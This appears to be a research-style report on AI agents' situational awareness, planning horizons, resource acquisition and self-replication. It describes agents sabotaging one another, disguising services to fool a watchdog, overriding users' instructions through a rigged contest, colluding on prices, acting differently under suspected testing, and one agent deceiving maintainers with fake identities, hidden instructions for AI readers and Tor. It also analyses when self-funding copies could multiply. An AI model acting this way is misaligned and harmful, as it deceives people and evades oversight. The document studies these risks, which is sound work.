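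Suppose one scout reports that the northern road is fast and another reports that it is slow. A listener can't yet tell which report is wrong, though at least one must be. A third report can break the tie. A listener that remembers the outcome can also discount the liar's next report about a road that no other scout has seen. Anthropic compared the models with two simple rules. One averaged all the reports despite the contradictions, and the other excluded the liar as soon as two other scouts had contradicted it.

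Most models made worse choices as the scout lied more often. In the routing task, accuracy fell to about 62% for the Sonnet models, an older and a newer one from a less expensive line, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. Newer models generally closed more of the performance gap between trusting everyone and knowing exactly whom to trust, and this ordering held in four scenarios.

The listener's task was easier in one respect because the liar worked alone. If two scouts had told the same false story, a rule that excludes anyone contradicted by two others would have excluded an honest scout. According to Anthropic, every model understood in the abstract that sources have their own incentives, but lacked the disposition to act on this without a prompt. If so, the weaker models' poor scores partly reflect propensity as well as capability, and warning the listener about liars might have improved them.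 Making agents more suspicious of everyone would not solve the problem, because groups of agents also fail when they ignore the one member who has the decisive fact.

### Three agents and one backend

In the second experiment, three copies of the same model had incompatible jobs. A backend, the part of a web service that runs on a server, was written in Python and sat on a shared machine. Each agent had its own machine and instructions to rewrite the backend in a different language, and none knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic based the scenario on behaviour it had seen in real use. The researchers ran 120 four-hour episodes for each model.

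An agent in this position finds that its new backend has stopped and another has replaced it. An intruder might be attacking its work, or a colleague might have different orders, and the evidence fits either explanation. But all the models quickly assumed that someone was obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another. They disabled each other's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly found and killed competing programs, and planted malicious code under another agent's name.

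The sabotage itself required accurate interpretation. An agent can evidently understand a rival's tools in detail without asking why the rival is there. One Opus 4.6 agent knew that a rival had a watchdog, a program that checks whether the right service is running. It planned to make its own Rust backend report itself as "typescript", so that the watchdog would identify it as the rival's. An Opus 4.8 agent expected the others to search for its kill script by name, so it planned to give the script a random, harmless-looking name.

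Retaliation made the first misreading harder to correct. Once one agent had killed another's program on a false suspicion, the second agent was responding to a real attack. All three agents ran the same model, so they were likely to hastily draw the same conclusion from the same traces.

Anthropic counted an episode as ending by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one refused to go on, and by truce if all three agreed on a resolution. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, which Anthropic attributes to the models' repeated failure to consider the other agents' goals. With Mythos 5, 98% of the 120 episodes ended in a truce. Agents reached truces after they recognised that the others were following conflicting instructions rather than attacking. In many of these episodes, they apologised in text files or in the messages that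 accompany code changes, removed their malicious code and asked for a person to step in.

An agent could read the situation correctly and still use force. One Mythos Preview agent considered revoking the others' access even though it acknowledged that they might be real colleagues. It thought the alternative might be an endless conflict that made the service unusable. In some Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 episodes, an agent locked the others out first and later reversed this as part of a truce. Anthropic concludes that the ability to resolve a conflict well does not simply rise with a model's other abilities, and that more capable models can take forceful action sooner.

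Some of the truces raise a problem of their own, because a negotiation among agents overrode users' instructions. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents agreed to a contest comparing how well the backend ran in each language. The Rust agent used its understanding of the others to tilt the terms. It looked for measures that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust, and warned itself not to appear self-serving in choosing them. When Rust won, the other two agents conceded and gave up the work their users had asked for.

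### Correct and mistaken readings

A model can read its situation correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion. In an example from OpenAI, a model might recognise that it is in an alignment test but conclude that the testers will reward it for always following instructions, when the intended behaviour is to refuse dangerous ones. By the end of capabilities-focused training, the model's reasoning in some scenarios was so elaborate that researchers struggled to tell whether the model believed it was in a test, or even in training.

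Suspecting a test can also make a model more careful. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6, the model became modestly more likely to cooperate with harmful instructions and misuse, according to a passage Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. The model may behave better when it thinks someone is testing it, so its test results would overstate how well it behaves in real use. But asking whether a request is genuine may also be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case the same awareness would protect people in real use. The finding fits both explanations, so it doesn't settle whether a developer should train the awareness away or keep it.

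Tests are rare in real use, so even an agent that is good at spotting them could be wrong most of the times it suspects one. Suppose, for illustration, that one session in a hundred is a test, and that an agent recognises 80% of tests but mistakes 20% of real sessions for tests. Out of 10,000 sessions, it correctly identifies 80 tests and wrongly labels 1,980 real sessions as tests. When it concludes that it is in a test, it is wrong about 96% of the time. An agent that knew how rare tests were could correct for this, but training may give it the impression that they are common, because it meets one exercise after another during training.

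Mistaking a real system for a simulation matters most when the agent has the power to do damage. Li and colleagues note that a model may behave badly because it believes that actions in a simulation have no consequences. If it mistakes a real server for a simulation and has an administrator's permissions, it can delete files or lock out accounts that people depend on. An agent that recognises the server as real can do equal damage if its goal calls for it, and better situational awareness would then only help it choose which files to delete.

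A misreading does more harm when an agent acts on it without checking. In the migration experiment, an agent that suspected an intruder could have left a message and waited for an answer, losing a few minutes if the suspicion was right. Disabling the other accounts locked out a colleague if the suspicion was wrong, and gave that colleague a reason to retaliate.

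## Planning across domains

An agent that reads its circumstances correctly still has to decide what to do first, what depends on that step, and what to try if the step fails. Plans differ in length (the number of steps that depend on earlier ones) and breadth (the number of kinds of work they combine). A program that spends a week repairing one database has a long, narrow plan. A program that writes a small tool, rents a server to run it and emails ten people to ask them to try it has a shorter but broader plan that combines software, money and persuasion.

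Long plans are difficult because errors accumulate. If an agent completes each step 95% of the time and can't recover from a failed one, it finishes a 30-step plan about 21% of the time. At 98% per step it finishes 55% of the time, and at 99% it finishes 74%. A small gain in per-step reliability can therefore produce a large gain in how often the agent completes whole tasks.

### How METR measures length

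METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, produces the best-known measure of length, the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page that tracks the results, explains the method. For most tasks, METR pays skilled people to attempt the work and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. An agent then attempts each task six separate times. METR fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve that relates the agent's chance of success to task length. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it crosses 80%.

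A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, and agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. METR would treat a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, rather than as one long task, because a thousand people could each take one. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

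### If failure were equally likely every minute

The simplest model of length assumes that an agent is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute of a task. If λ is the failure rate per minute, the chance of getting through a task of t minutes is

S(t) = e^(−λt)

This falls to 80% at t = ln 1.25/λ and to 50% at t = ln 2/λ. The ratio of the first time to the second is ln 1.25/ln 2, or about 0.32, and doesn't depend on λ. Both good and bad agents should therefore have an 80% horizon about a third as long as their 50% horizon.

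The measured ratios are lower. On its original task suite, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes for 50% success and 27 minutes for 80%. The forum post *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) relayed METR's figures for two earlier OpenAI models.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | 80% horizon under constant failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 0.22 | 30 min |
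| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 0.18 | 44 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 0.09 | 1 h 33 min |

From o3 to Claude Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon tripled while the 80% horizon grew by seven minutes.

The simple model fails mainly because tasks of the same length are not equally hard for an agent. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, six attempts would all end the same way on only about 3% of tasks.

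Mixing two kinds of task is enough to produce a low ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon. Suppose an agent makes a fatal mistake on average once an hour in half of the tasks and once every twenty hours in the other half. The failure rate is constant within each task, but over the whole set the 50% horizon is about 2 hours 15 minutes and the 80% horizon is about 28 minutes, which are close to GPT-5's figures. The hard tasks pull the success rate below 80% early, and the easy tasks then slow the decline.

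Subject matter is one source of such differences. An outside reader of METR's data noted that Claude Opus 4.5 completed about a quarter of the tasks lasting two to four hours, most of them in cybersecurity, but about half of those lasting four to sixteen hours. Chance may also have contributed to the model's very low ratio of 80% horizon to 50% horizon. METR's 95% confidence interval for the 50% horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, because the suite had too few long tasks to set a firm upper limit. Even if the 50% horizon were at the bottom of that interval, though, an 80% horizon of 27 minutes would give a ratio of 0.25.

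Because of the shape of its success curve, an owner who judged Claude Opus 4.5 by its failures on short jobs would underestimate how often it could finish a long one. It failed about one 27-minute job in five. A logistic curve through its two published points, drawn against the logarithm of task length as METR does, gives it about a 33% chance of completing a sixteen-hour job. An agent with the same 50% horizon but a constant failure rate would fail about one 27-minute job in sixteen and complete the sixteen-hour job about 10% of the time.

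### Horizons in late 2026

The measurements have repeatedly had too few long tasks. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, increasing the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. In May, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

On 20 November, METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which presents new evaluations of public models and includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The article gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months, which would multiply the horizon by ten each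 year, compared with eight under the earlier trend of doubling every four months.

The estimate of "about a working week" needs wide error bars. METR treats the human time for each task as exactly known, although it sometimes comes from a few attempts or an expert's estimate. The blog post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data with that uncertainty included, which widened the confidence intervals by 14%. If the human times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3. The true value of a 40-hour horizon could then be about 17 or 92 hours. Counting people's failed attempts as well as their successes raised the horizons by 28–47%. The horizons can also change depending on how METR scores runs in which a model cheats.

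The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of this analysis, so the growth rate is more certain than the current level. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are and bias the measured growth rate.

### Why breadth matters in an ecology

People usually build a safeguard for one domain. An auction site checks bids, a bank checks payments, and a mail filter checks for malicious attachments. Suppose an auction for computing time limits how much one account can buy in a night, and a firm's bidding program needs more. A program that can plan only within the auction has no other options, but one that plans more broadly could rewrite the firm's jobs to need less time, or write to another firm and offer to buy its unused allowance.

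Rewriting the jobs is good engineering, but buying the other firm's allowance may defeat the purpose of the limit. No check would stop the purchase, because both accounts stay under the limit, the payment is ordinary, and the letter has no attachment. Someone would have to look at the bids, the payment and the letter together to recognise the plan.

How much an agent gains from having skills in several domains depends on whether its plan needs all of them or only one. For example, an agent might succeed 90% of the time at a software step, 60% at a payment and 50% at persuading someone, with independent outcomes. A plan that needs all three steps would work 27% of the time. If any one were enough and the agent could try all three, it would succeed 98% of the time, and still 80% of the time if the software route were blocked. A broad agent may therefore be poor at running a complicated project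 but hard to stop when there are several ways to reach its goal.

*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) compares giving an AI agent an objective to writing a contract. Neither can cover every case, so a developer can't be sure what the agent is optimising. A limit on bids is incomplete in the same way, since its author would have had to foresee the letter to the other firm in order to cover it. Hadfield and Koh describe agents whose plans require them to form economic relationships and make transactions. They also suggest that skill learned in one domain may carry over to others, which could lead firms that use such agents to expand into new industries.

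OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a related test of whether a model will go beyond its intended scope when its task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. Sol's result is evidence that a capable model may look for a way outside its instructions when the permitted way fails. Astra's result is less reassuring than it would otherwise be because it comes from the developer's own test, and recent models often recognise when they are being tested. Neither figure measures how well a model can combine software, money and persuasion once it goes beyond its scope.

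Computer-use benchmarks measure a less demanding kind of breadth, the ability to operate many different programs. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6% on one of them, OSWorld 2.0, taking roughly 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scores 65.7% and takes roughly 75 minutes. An agent in a computational ecology also has to deal with people and other agents, who may ignore it, misunderstand it or refuse its requests.

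### The AI Village

The AI Village puts agents in that position for months. AI Digest, a research initiative that follows AI capabilities, runs it. Each agent has a virtual computer, a memory file, email, shared documents and a group chat. The project began with four agents running two hours a day and has grown to 27 running eight hours a day. They usually spend one to three weeks on a goal, such as opening merchandise stores, reducing global poverty or forecasting the effects of AI. Kozobarich followed the Village as an outside observer in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*.

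The agents' memory limits how long their plans can stay coherent. An agent takes one action at a time, such as a click or a message. After 40 actions it decides what to add to its memory file, and when the file grows too long, it writes a summary and continues from that. This process preserves conclusions better than the doubts about them. A note such as "that issue has been resolved" may remain after the reason for it is lost, and the agent then relies on it as fact. The agents also write handoff notes and lists of lessons, but they seldom reread them and often relearn the same lessons.

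The poverty project needed both software and persuasion. The agents built a web tool that checks whether people are eligible for benefits, then pitched it to charities. One charity, Heifer International, sent a polite and probably automated rejection. The agents took this as proof that the tool was useful and wrote into their memory that all future outreach should mention it. By the end of the campaign, they were telling other people that Heifer's teams used the tool to check the eligibility of more than 100 million potential beneficiaries. Because the plan included outreach as well as software, the error reached strangers by email instead of staying in a file.

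In a fundraiser for Doctors Without Borders, the agents planned around the risk that people would not trust a campaign run by AI. They spent more effort on ways for donors to verify the campaign than on reaching donors. Capability was only part of the problem, because the agents also had rules against contacting strangers. But Kozobarich found that they mistook verification for the main obstacle to donations.

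Agents also struggle to tell when a plan is finished or has grown too large. When AI Digest gave them a tool for asking people to do physical tasks, one proposed a worldwide artwork visible from a satellite, and another reduced this to a scavenger hunt. Within five minutes they had expanded the hunt to include buried time capsules, environmental sensors, surveys of public infrastructure and activities timed across 24 time zones. The agents judged each addition by the one before it, much as a hunt's locations seem to need records and the records a dashboard, and stopped considering whether they could carry out the whole plan.

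Other agents stopped too soon. After several short sessions with technical faults, Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly promised to make progress and then quit 80 minutes early. AI Digest eventually added automatic reminders for idle agents.

In one exercise, agents had to combine programming with deception while building a role-playing game together. Each day, a secret die roll made some of them saboteurs, who had to slip a reference to an egg into the code unnoticed. Some gave themselves away in the group chat before anyone caught them. But an agent that deceives badly can still succeed if the agents around it are easily persuaded. Claude Sonnet 4.5 admitted in a progress update that it was a saboteur, then denied having said so. Another agent produced the timestamped log, but the denial was so confident that the group came to doubt its own records.

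People could not always correct a mistaken plan. The agents once spent a day searching for a document that they had invented. When people told them that it didn't exist, the agents decided that the people were misleading them and cited their logs as evidence, although the logs were only a record of the search.

The Village is not a controlled experiment, so its episodes can't give a rate of failure, and several involve models that newer ones have replaced. Kozobarich expects larger memories and better reasoning to remove some of the basic errors, but not those that arise when agents treat agreement among themselves as proof. In these episodes, broad plans often went wrong in work that no automatic test could score, such as judging what a rejection letter meant or when to stop adding features.

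### Whether skill at software carries over

Nearly all the tasks METR uses to measure time horizons have automatic scoring. METR draws them mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and makes them self-contained, with clear criteria for success. It acknowledges that agents do worse on messier tasks and that their performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check. A sceptic can therefore accept that horizons are growing quickly and still doubt that agents can carry out long plans in messy settings.

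One reason for this doubt is that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, works best where a computer can check the answer, as in code and mathematics. It is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where success may take months to confirm. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a Newsroom America article that relays a report by MIT Technology Review, describes two of the judgement-based tasks in METR's November update. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

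Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found a similar gap when trying six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. None of the models, including the two that lead Epoch's index of general capability, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an essay from November 2026, makes the most detailed sceptical case. It uses data that Google and OpenAI have published about their own work to estimate an 80% horizon on real tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is generous because it allows for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faulty tools. Horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's. The gap is also growing, according to the essay, since OpenAI's 80% horizon on real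 work rose much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted.

Some of this gap arises because METR's times were set by people who were new to each task, and someone who knows the project works faster. The essay cites an estimate that this difference could account for as much as a factor of ten. If it did, the remaining factor of three or four would equal about seven or eight months of progress at one doubling every four months.

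Agents have also improved at messy work. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October, the success rate of OpenAI's agents on real research tasks rose from 23% to 46% for tasks needing two to four hours of human work, and from 13% to 35% for tasks needing four to eight hours. METR also found exponential growth in other domains, though from very different starting points. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude.

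OpenAI's results and the sceptical essay conflict less than they appear to. A 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours implies a 50% horizon of two or three hours, about ten times the essay's 80% horizon. This comparison is rough because the essay adjusted its figure, but the ratio is close to the one between Claude Opus 4.5's 50% and 80% horizons. When success rates fall this slowly as tasks get longer, success on long tasks can double while the 80% horizon hardly changes, as happened between o3 and Claude Opus 4.5.

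Agents' success varies widely within software work, and they do well at some other tasks. In OpenAI's breakdown, they succeeded at 79% of tasks involving monitoring training runs, 35% of those involving launching them, and 25% of those involving writing the code that serves models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also reports, from the same research, success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. The tasks may differ in length, so the percentages can't be used to rank the skills. The communication figure also may not apply to contacting strangers, because writing to colleagues who want an answer is easier than persuading a charity that has never heard of the sender.

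Employers have good reason to prefer the 80% horizon, because checking and repairing failed work takes time, but it is less suitable for measuring danger, because an agent pursuing a goal that its operators did not set may need to succeed only once. If ten agents each had an independent 35% chance at a task of four to eight hours, at least one would succeed about 99% of the time. But GPT-5 failed every attempt at about a third of its mid-length tasks, and running ten copies of such an agent would not help with those tasks. Repetition helps where an agent sometimes succeeds, provided that nobody notices the failed attempts and intervenes first.

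## Recruiting resources and making copies

Ten attempts at a task cost about ten times as much as one, so an agent that keeps trying needs money, or computing time that someone else pays for, and usually an account through which to use it. Its owner may supply all of this, but the safety concern is that the agent might try to get more. The best-known argument that an agent would do so, whatever its goal, is older than language-model agents.

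### Why almost any goal gives a reason to gather resources

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain tendencies, or "drives", including one to acquire resources, unless their designers explicitly counteract them. His example in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk on the paper, was a robot whose only goal is to play chess. Extra processors would improve its moves, copies on other machines would play more games, and being switched off would stop it from playing. Omohundro concluded that a carelessly designed chess robot would resist being switched off, try to steal resources, and break into other machines to copy itself.

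This conclusion assumes that the robot has a goal in the outside world, chooses the actions most likely to achieve it, can look far enough ahead to see that a second machine would help, and has no other values that would count against stealing one. Omohundro defended the idea of such a single-minded agent with a theorem from economics. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will waste fuel driving in circles, and rivals can exploit the inconsistency. He expected competition and self-improvement to remove such flaws until the agent acts as if it were maximising the expected value of a single score, its utility function.

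Benson-Tilsen and Soares later built a mathematical version. The Future of Life Institute's *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* quotes them as stating that, under very general assumptions, "intelligent rational agents will tend to seize all available resources". The claim is less general than it sounds, because their model divides the world into regions and has fixed rules for how resources in one region produce more.

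In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) objects that an agent may find something useful without pursuing it. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the law. It is a further claim that agents would pursue enough power to permanently disempower humanity. Defenders of that claim often point to agents that learned the wrong goal in training. In one case, developers rewarded an agent for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see, and it put a bucket over its head. Thorstad answers that most such cases involve very simple systems, whereas language models understand morality fairly well. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research if it were superintelligent and its only aim were to cure cancer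 quickly, and it refused.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, had already replied to an earlier paper in which Thorstad made a similar case. Tarsney assumes that an agent maximises expected utility, but nothing about which outcomes it prefers, so each outcome is equally likely to be its favourite. Suppose one door leads only to outcome A, while another lets the agent choose later between B, C and D. The probability that its favourite is behind the second door is 3/4, or n/(n + 1) if that door leads to n outcomes. Resources are like the second door because they keep more outcomes within reach.

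Tarsney finds some truth in Omohundro's argument but shows that it often yields no prediction. For example, $400 and an administrator's password make different things possible, and nobody can say which gives an agent more power without knowing the agent's goals. The argument is more predictive when an agent has a real chance of almost absolute power, because such power would put nearly every outcome within reach and so serve nearly every goal.

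This reply does not answer Thorstad's bank robbery example. Drawing goals at random treats an agent's values as unknown, but developers know something about them, because they train agents on human writing and then train them against theft and fraud. The usefulness of resources gives an agent a reason to acquire them, but its training may have given it a stronger reason not to. Thorstad also argues mainly against the catastrophic version of the claim. A program that took over a hundred servers would worry their owners even if it would never try to take over anything else. GPT-4o's refusal is weak evidence about that case, because it shows how a model responds to a hypothetical plan, not what an agent does with a real task and a command line.

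### Money

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), the most widely used test of whether agents can make money, has an agent run a simulated vending machine. Backlund and Petersson introduced it partly because acquiring capital is a step in many scenarios of dangerous AI. The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to operate the machine. It searches the web for wholesalers, emails them orders, sets prices, and directs a second agent that stocks the machine and collects the cash. A language model writes the wholesalers' replies, and a formula calculates each day's sales from price, weekday, season and weather. The run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent can't pay the daily fee for ten days in a row. The agent's score is its cash plus the wholesale value of unsold stock.

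Over five runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218 and o3-mini with $907. The one person who attempted the task worked for five hours and finished with $844. The models were much less reliable than these averages suggest, and each sold nothing in its worst run. In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated an order as delivered before it had arrived, failed to stock the machine, and announced that the business was closed. When the $2 fee kept coming out of its account, it tried to contact the FBI. Such breakdowns did not cluster around the point where the model's working memory filled up, so more memory alone would probably not have prevented them.

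Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a harder version that lasts a full simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged just over $8,000 and Gemini 3 Pro just under $5,500, according to Futurism, a news site. Andon Labs, the company that created both versions, estimates that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000. Opus 4.6 started with $500 and ended, on average, with about an eighth of that estimate.

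In the Arena version, several agents each run a machine at the same location. They can email one another, which lets them agree on prices as well as compete. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a test with Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that, across all runs, Opus 5 broke 11 truces, GPT-5.6 Sol two and Kimi K3 one. Opus 5 also invented competitors' quotes to bargain with suppliers. It noted that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, the main US competition law, but later proposed splitting up the products or setting price floors.

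Opus 5 evidently understood the rule, which weakens Thorstad's inference from moral understanding to good behaviour. It may also have known that the customers were simulated. If so, the test shows how it plays a business game rather than how it would treat real customers.

A model's final balance depends on both its ability and its scruples. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 earned less than earlier models, and that the company could find none of the deceptive or power-seeking behaviour those models had shown. Anderson relays Anthropic's explanation that the bad behaviour came from business-specific training and from training to resist hostile agents, and says it disappeared once Anthropic left these out for Opus 4.8. "Disappeared" is slightly too strong, since Andon Labs still saw the model join price cartels, though less often. The improvement in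 behaviour didn't last. Twelve days later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) called Claude Fable 5 "a step back toward the earlier models".

Opus 4.8's lower balance may therefore reflect honesty as much as inability. *AutoVend* (2026), which presents a newer vending benchmark, makes the related criticism that final outcomes alone show little about why agents succeed or fail.

Real shops have been harder for AI agents to run than simulated ones. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small automated store in the company's San Francisco office for about a month and came close to success, but failed in curious ways. In both the simulation and the office, people gave the agent its starting money and place of business, which an agent acting against its owner's wishes would have to find for itself.

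### Computing power and copies

An agent can use computing power to do more work or to run another copy of itself. If it sets up the copy by opening a second account with the company that sells access to the model, the company can switch off both copies. An independent copy needs its own set of the model's weights, a large file of numbers produced by training, and a machine with enough processors and memory to run them.

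RepliBench, a benchmark from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), breaks self-replication into separate tasks. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the benchmark's 20 evaluations, which cover obtaining weights, obtaining computing power, replicating onto it, and persisting there. One task requires an agent to pass the identity checks that financial services run on new customers, and another requires it to buy computing time from a cloud provider. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on these 11 evaluations. By summer 2025, two models had succeeded more than 60% of the time.

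Agents were best at the early stages, such as getting money and computing power. They struggled to copy themselves onto a new machine and to keep their access to it. An agent can therefore average 60% across the stages and still be unlikely to complete the whole sequence. For example, a hypothetical agent that succeeds 90%, 80%, 40% and 30% of the time at four independent stages averages 60%, but it completes all four only about 9% of the time.

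AISI cautions that these tasks are simplified versions of real actions and that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would also have to remain undetected. Some of the simplifications are unavoidable, since a government body can't let an agent defraud a bank to test whether it can. The report covers models released up to October 2025, so its figures are probably too low for current ones. The figures measure only capability, and AISI had found no evidence at the time of models trying to replicate unprompted.

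### Accounts, identities and people

An agent usually needs an account before it can rent a server, publish code or receive a payment. Opening one can take seconds, though some services limit how many a customer may hold. It takes much longer to gain enough trust that a stranger will act on what the account's owner writes. In July 2026, agents in one of AISI's tests tried to get both accounts and this kind of trust.

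AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, covers 122 runs with seven models. The institute was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent has to solve a security challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data. Staff gave the agents open internet access to download tools, and switched off the filters developers use to block cyberattacks. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

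Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort by a Mythos 5 agent. According to extracts from the technical report that Willison (2026) reproduces on his blog, the agent searched GitHub for words from its task and found a public project that it seems to have wrongly believed was part of the challenge. It submitted a change containing malicious code, which would take effect only if a maintainer approved the change.

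To get that approval, the agent emailed both maintainers under invented identities and hid instructions in a bug report for any AI coding assistant that read it. It also told the next AI agent, in a message made to look like an automatic notice, that the change already had approval. A suspicious member of the public ran the code in an isolated environment, and one user warned everyone that it was malware. The agent denied this. It planned to wait a few minutes so that a second review would look independent, then claimed from another account to have reviewed the code and found nothing wrong. It used the first account to thank the second for verifying the code. A maintainer refused to approve the change.

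The agent could easily create as many identities as it liked, but none had a history that gave the maintainer a reason to trust it. The institute's persuasion experiments give some idea of whether a stronger model would do better. In political conversations, larger models changed people's attitudes more, but training a model specifically to persuade helped more than making it larger. A maintainer is probably harder to persuade than a study participant, because approving bad code has consequences and the maintainer can read the code.

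One agent left public instructions for reusing its accounts, so later agents could still use them after it had stopped. Even if someone shuts down an agent, its successors may therefore be better equipped than it was. AISI had to work with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind.

Agents can also recruit each other, as they did on the message board they used in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. An agent that reads text is in some ways easier to recruit than a person. For example, the bug report with hidden instructions would have worked as long as the coding assistant reading it mistook those instructions for orders it should follow.

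The episode resembles what Omohundro predicted, on a small scale. The agent had a harmless goal, and AISI concluded that it deceived people as a by-product of pursuing it. Omohundro had also expected agents to treat barriers as problems to solve. When network restrictions interfered with its use of GitHub, the agent went through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, and this set off the alert that exposed it. But the agents gathered only the resources the challenge seemed to require. None of them attacked the institute's systems or tried to break out of the test environment, steps that would have been useful for a much wider range of goals.

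AISI's choices also contributed. In several runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the intended scope. AISI also hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it assumed their training made this unnecessary. The error can't fully explain the behavior, since some runs showed it even when the agent had everything it needed to solve the challenge properly. AISI doesn't know how far the agents believed that the people they wrote to were real.

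### When self-funding copies multiply

An agent that can earn money, buy computing power and copy itself could in principle pay for its own descendants. Suppose that N copies are running. Each earns r dollars a day and costs c dollars a day to run, so together they have N(r − c) left over. If they spend all of it on new copies at K dollars each, they add N(r − c)/K copies a day. Meanwhile, cloud providers, banks and police shut down a fraction δ of the copies each day. The population changes at the rate

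dN/dt = [(r − c)/K − δ]N

and grows if (r − c)/K is greater than δ. A copy takes K/(r − c) days to earn the price of another and lasts 1/δ days on average, so the condition means that a copy must pay for its replacement in less than an average lifetime.

Suppose r = 60, c = 40, K = 400 and δ = 0.04. Each copy makes a profit of $20 a day, so it earns the price of a new copy in 20 days, and it lasts 25 days on average. The population gains 5% a day and loses 4%, so it grows by a net 1% a day and doubles about every 69 days.

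Growth in this example is fragile. If earnings fall by a tenth, to $54, the surplus falls by 30%, to $14, and the population shrinks by half a percent a day. Raising the daily shutdown rate from 4% to 5% would by itself stop growth. Growth also lowers earnings if the copies all look for the same kind of work, because each new copy reduces what the others can charge. The population stops growing when daily earnings per copy fall to c + δK, or $56. If every hundred copies lowered daily earnings by a dollar, that would happen at 400 copies.

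The equation assumes that the copies share their money. If each one saves alone, it loses its savings when someone shuts it down. With the same numbers, a copy has a 45% chance of surviving the 20 days it needs to pay for its first successor, a 20% chance of surviving long enough to pay for a second, and so on. Each copy produces about 0.82 successors on average, so the population dies out. Solitary copies need (r − c)/K to exceed δ/ln 2, about 0.058 here, which means earning a little over $63 a day instead of $56. Sharing money therefore turns a shrinking population into a growing one without any copy becoming better at its job, but it also puts the money in one account that a bank can freeze.

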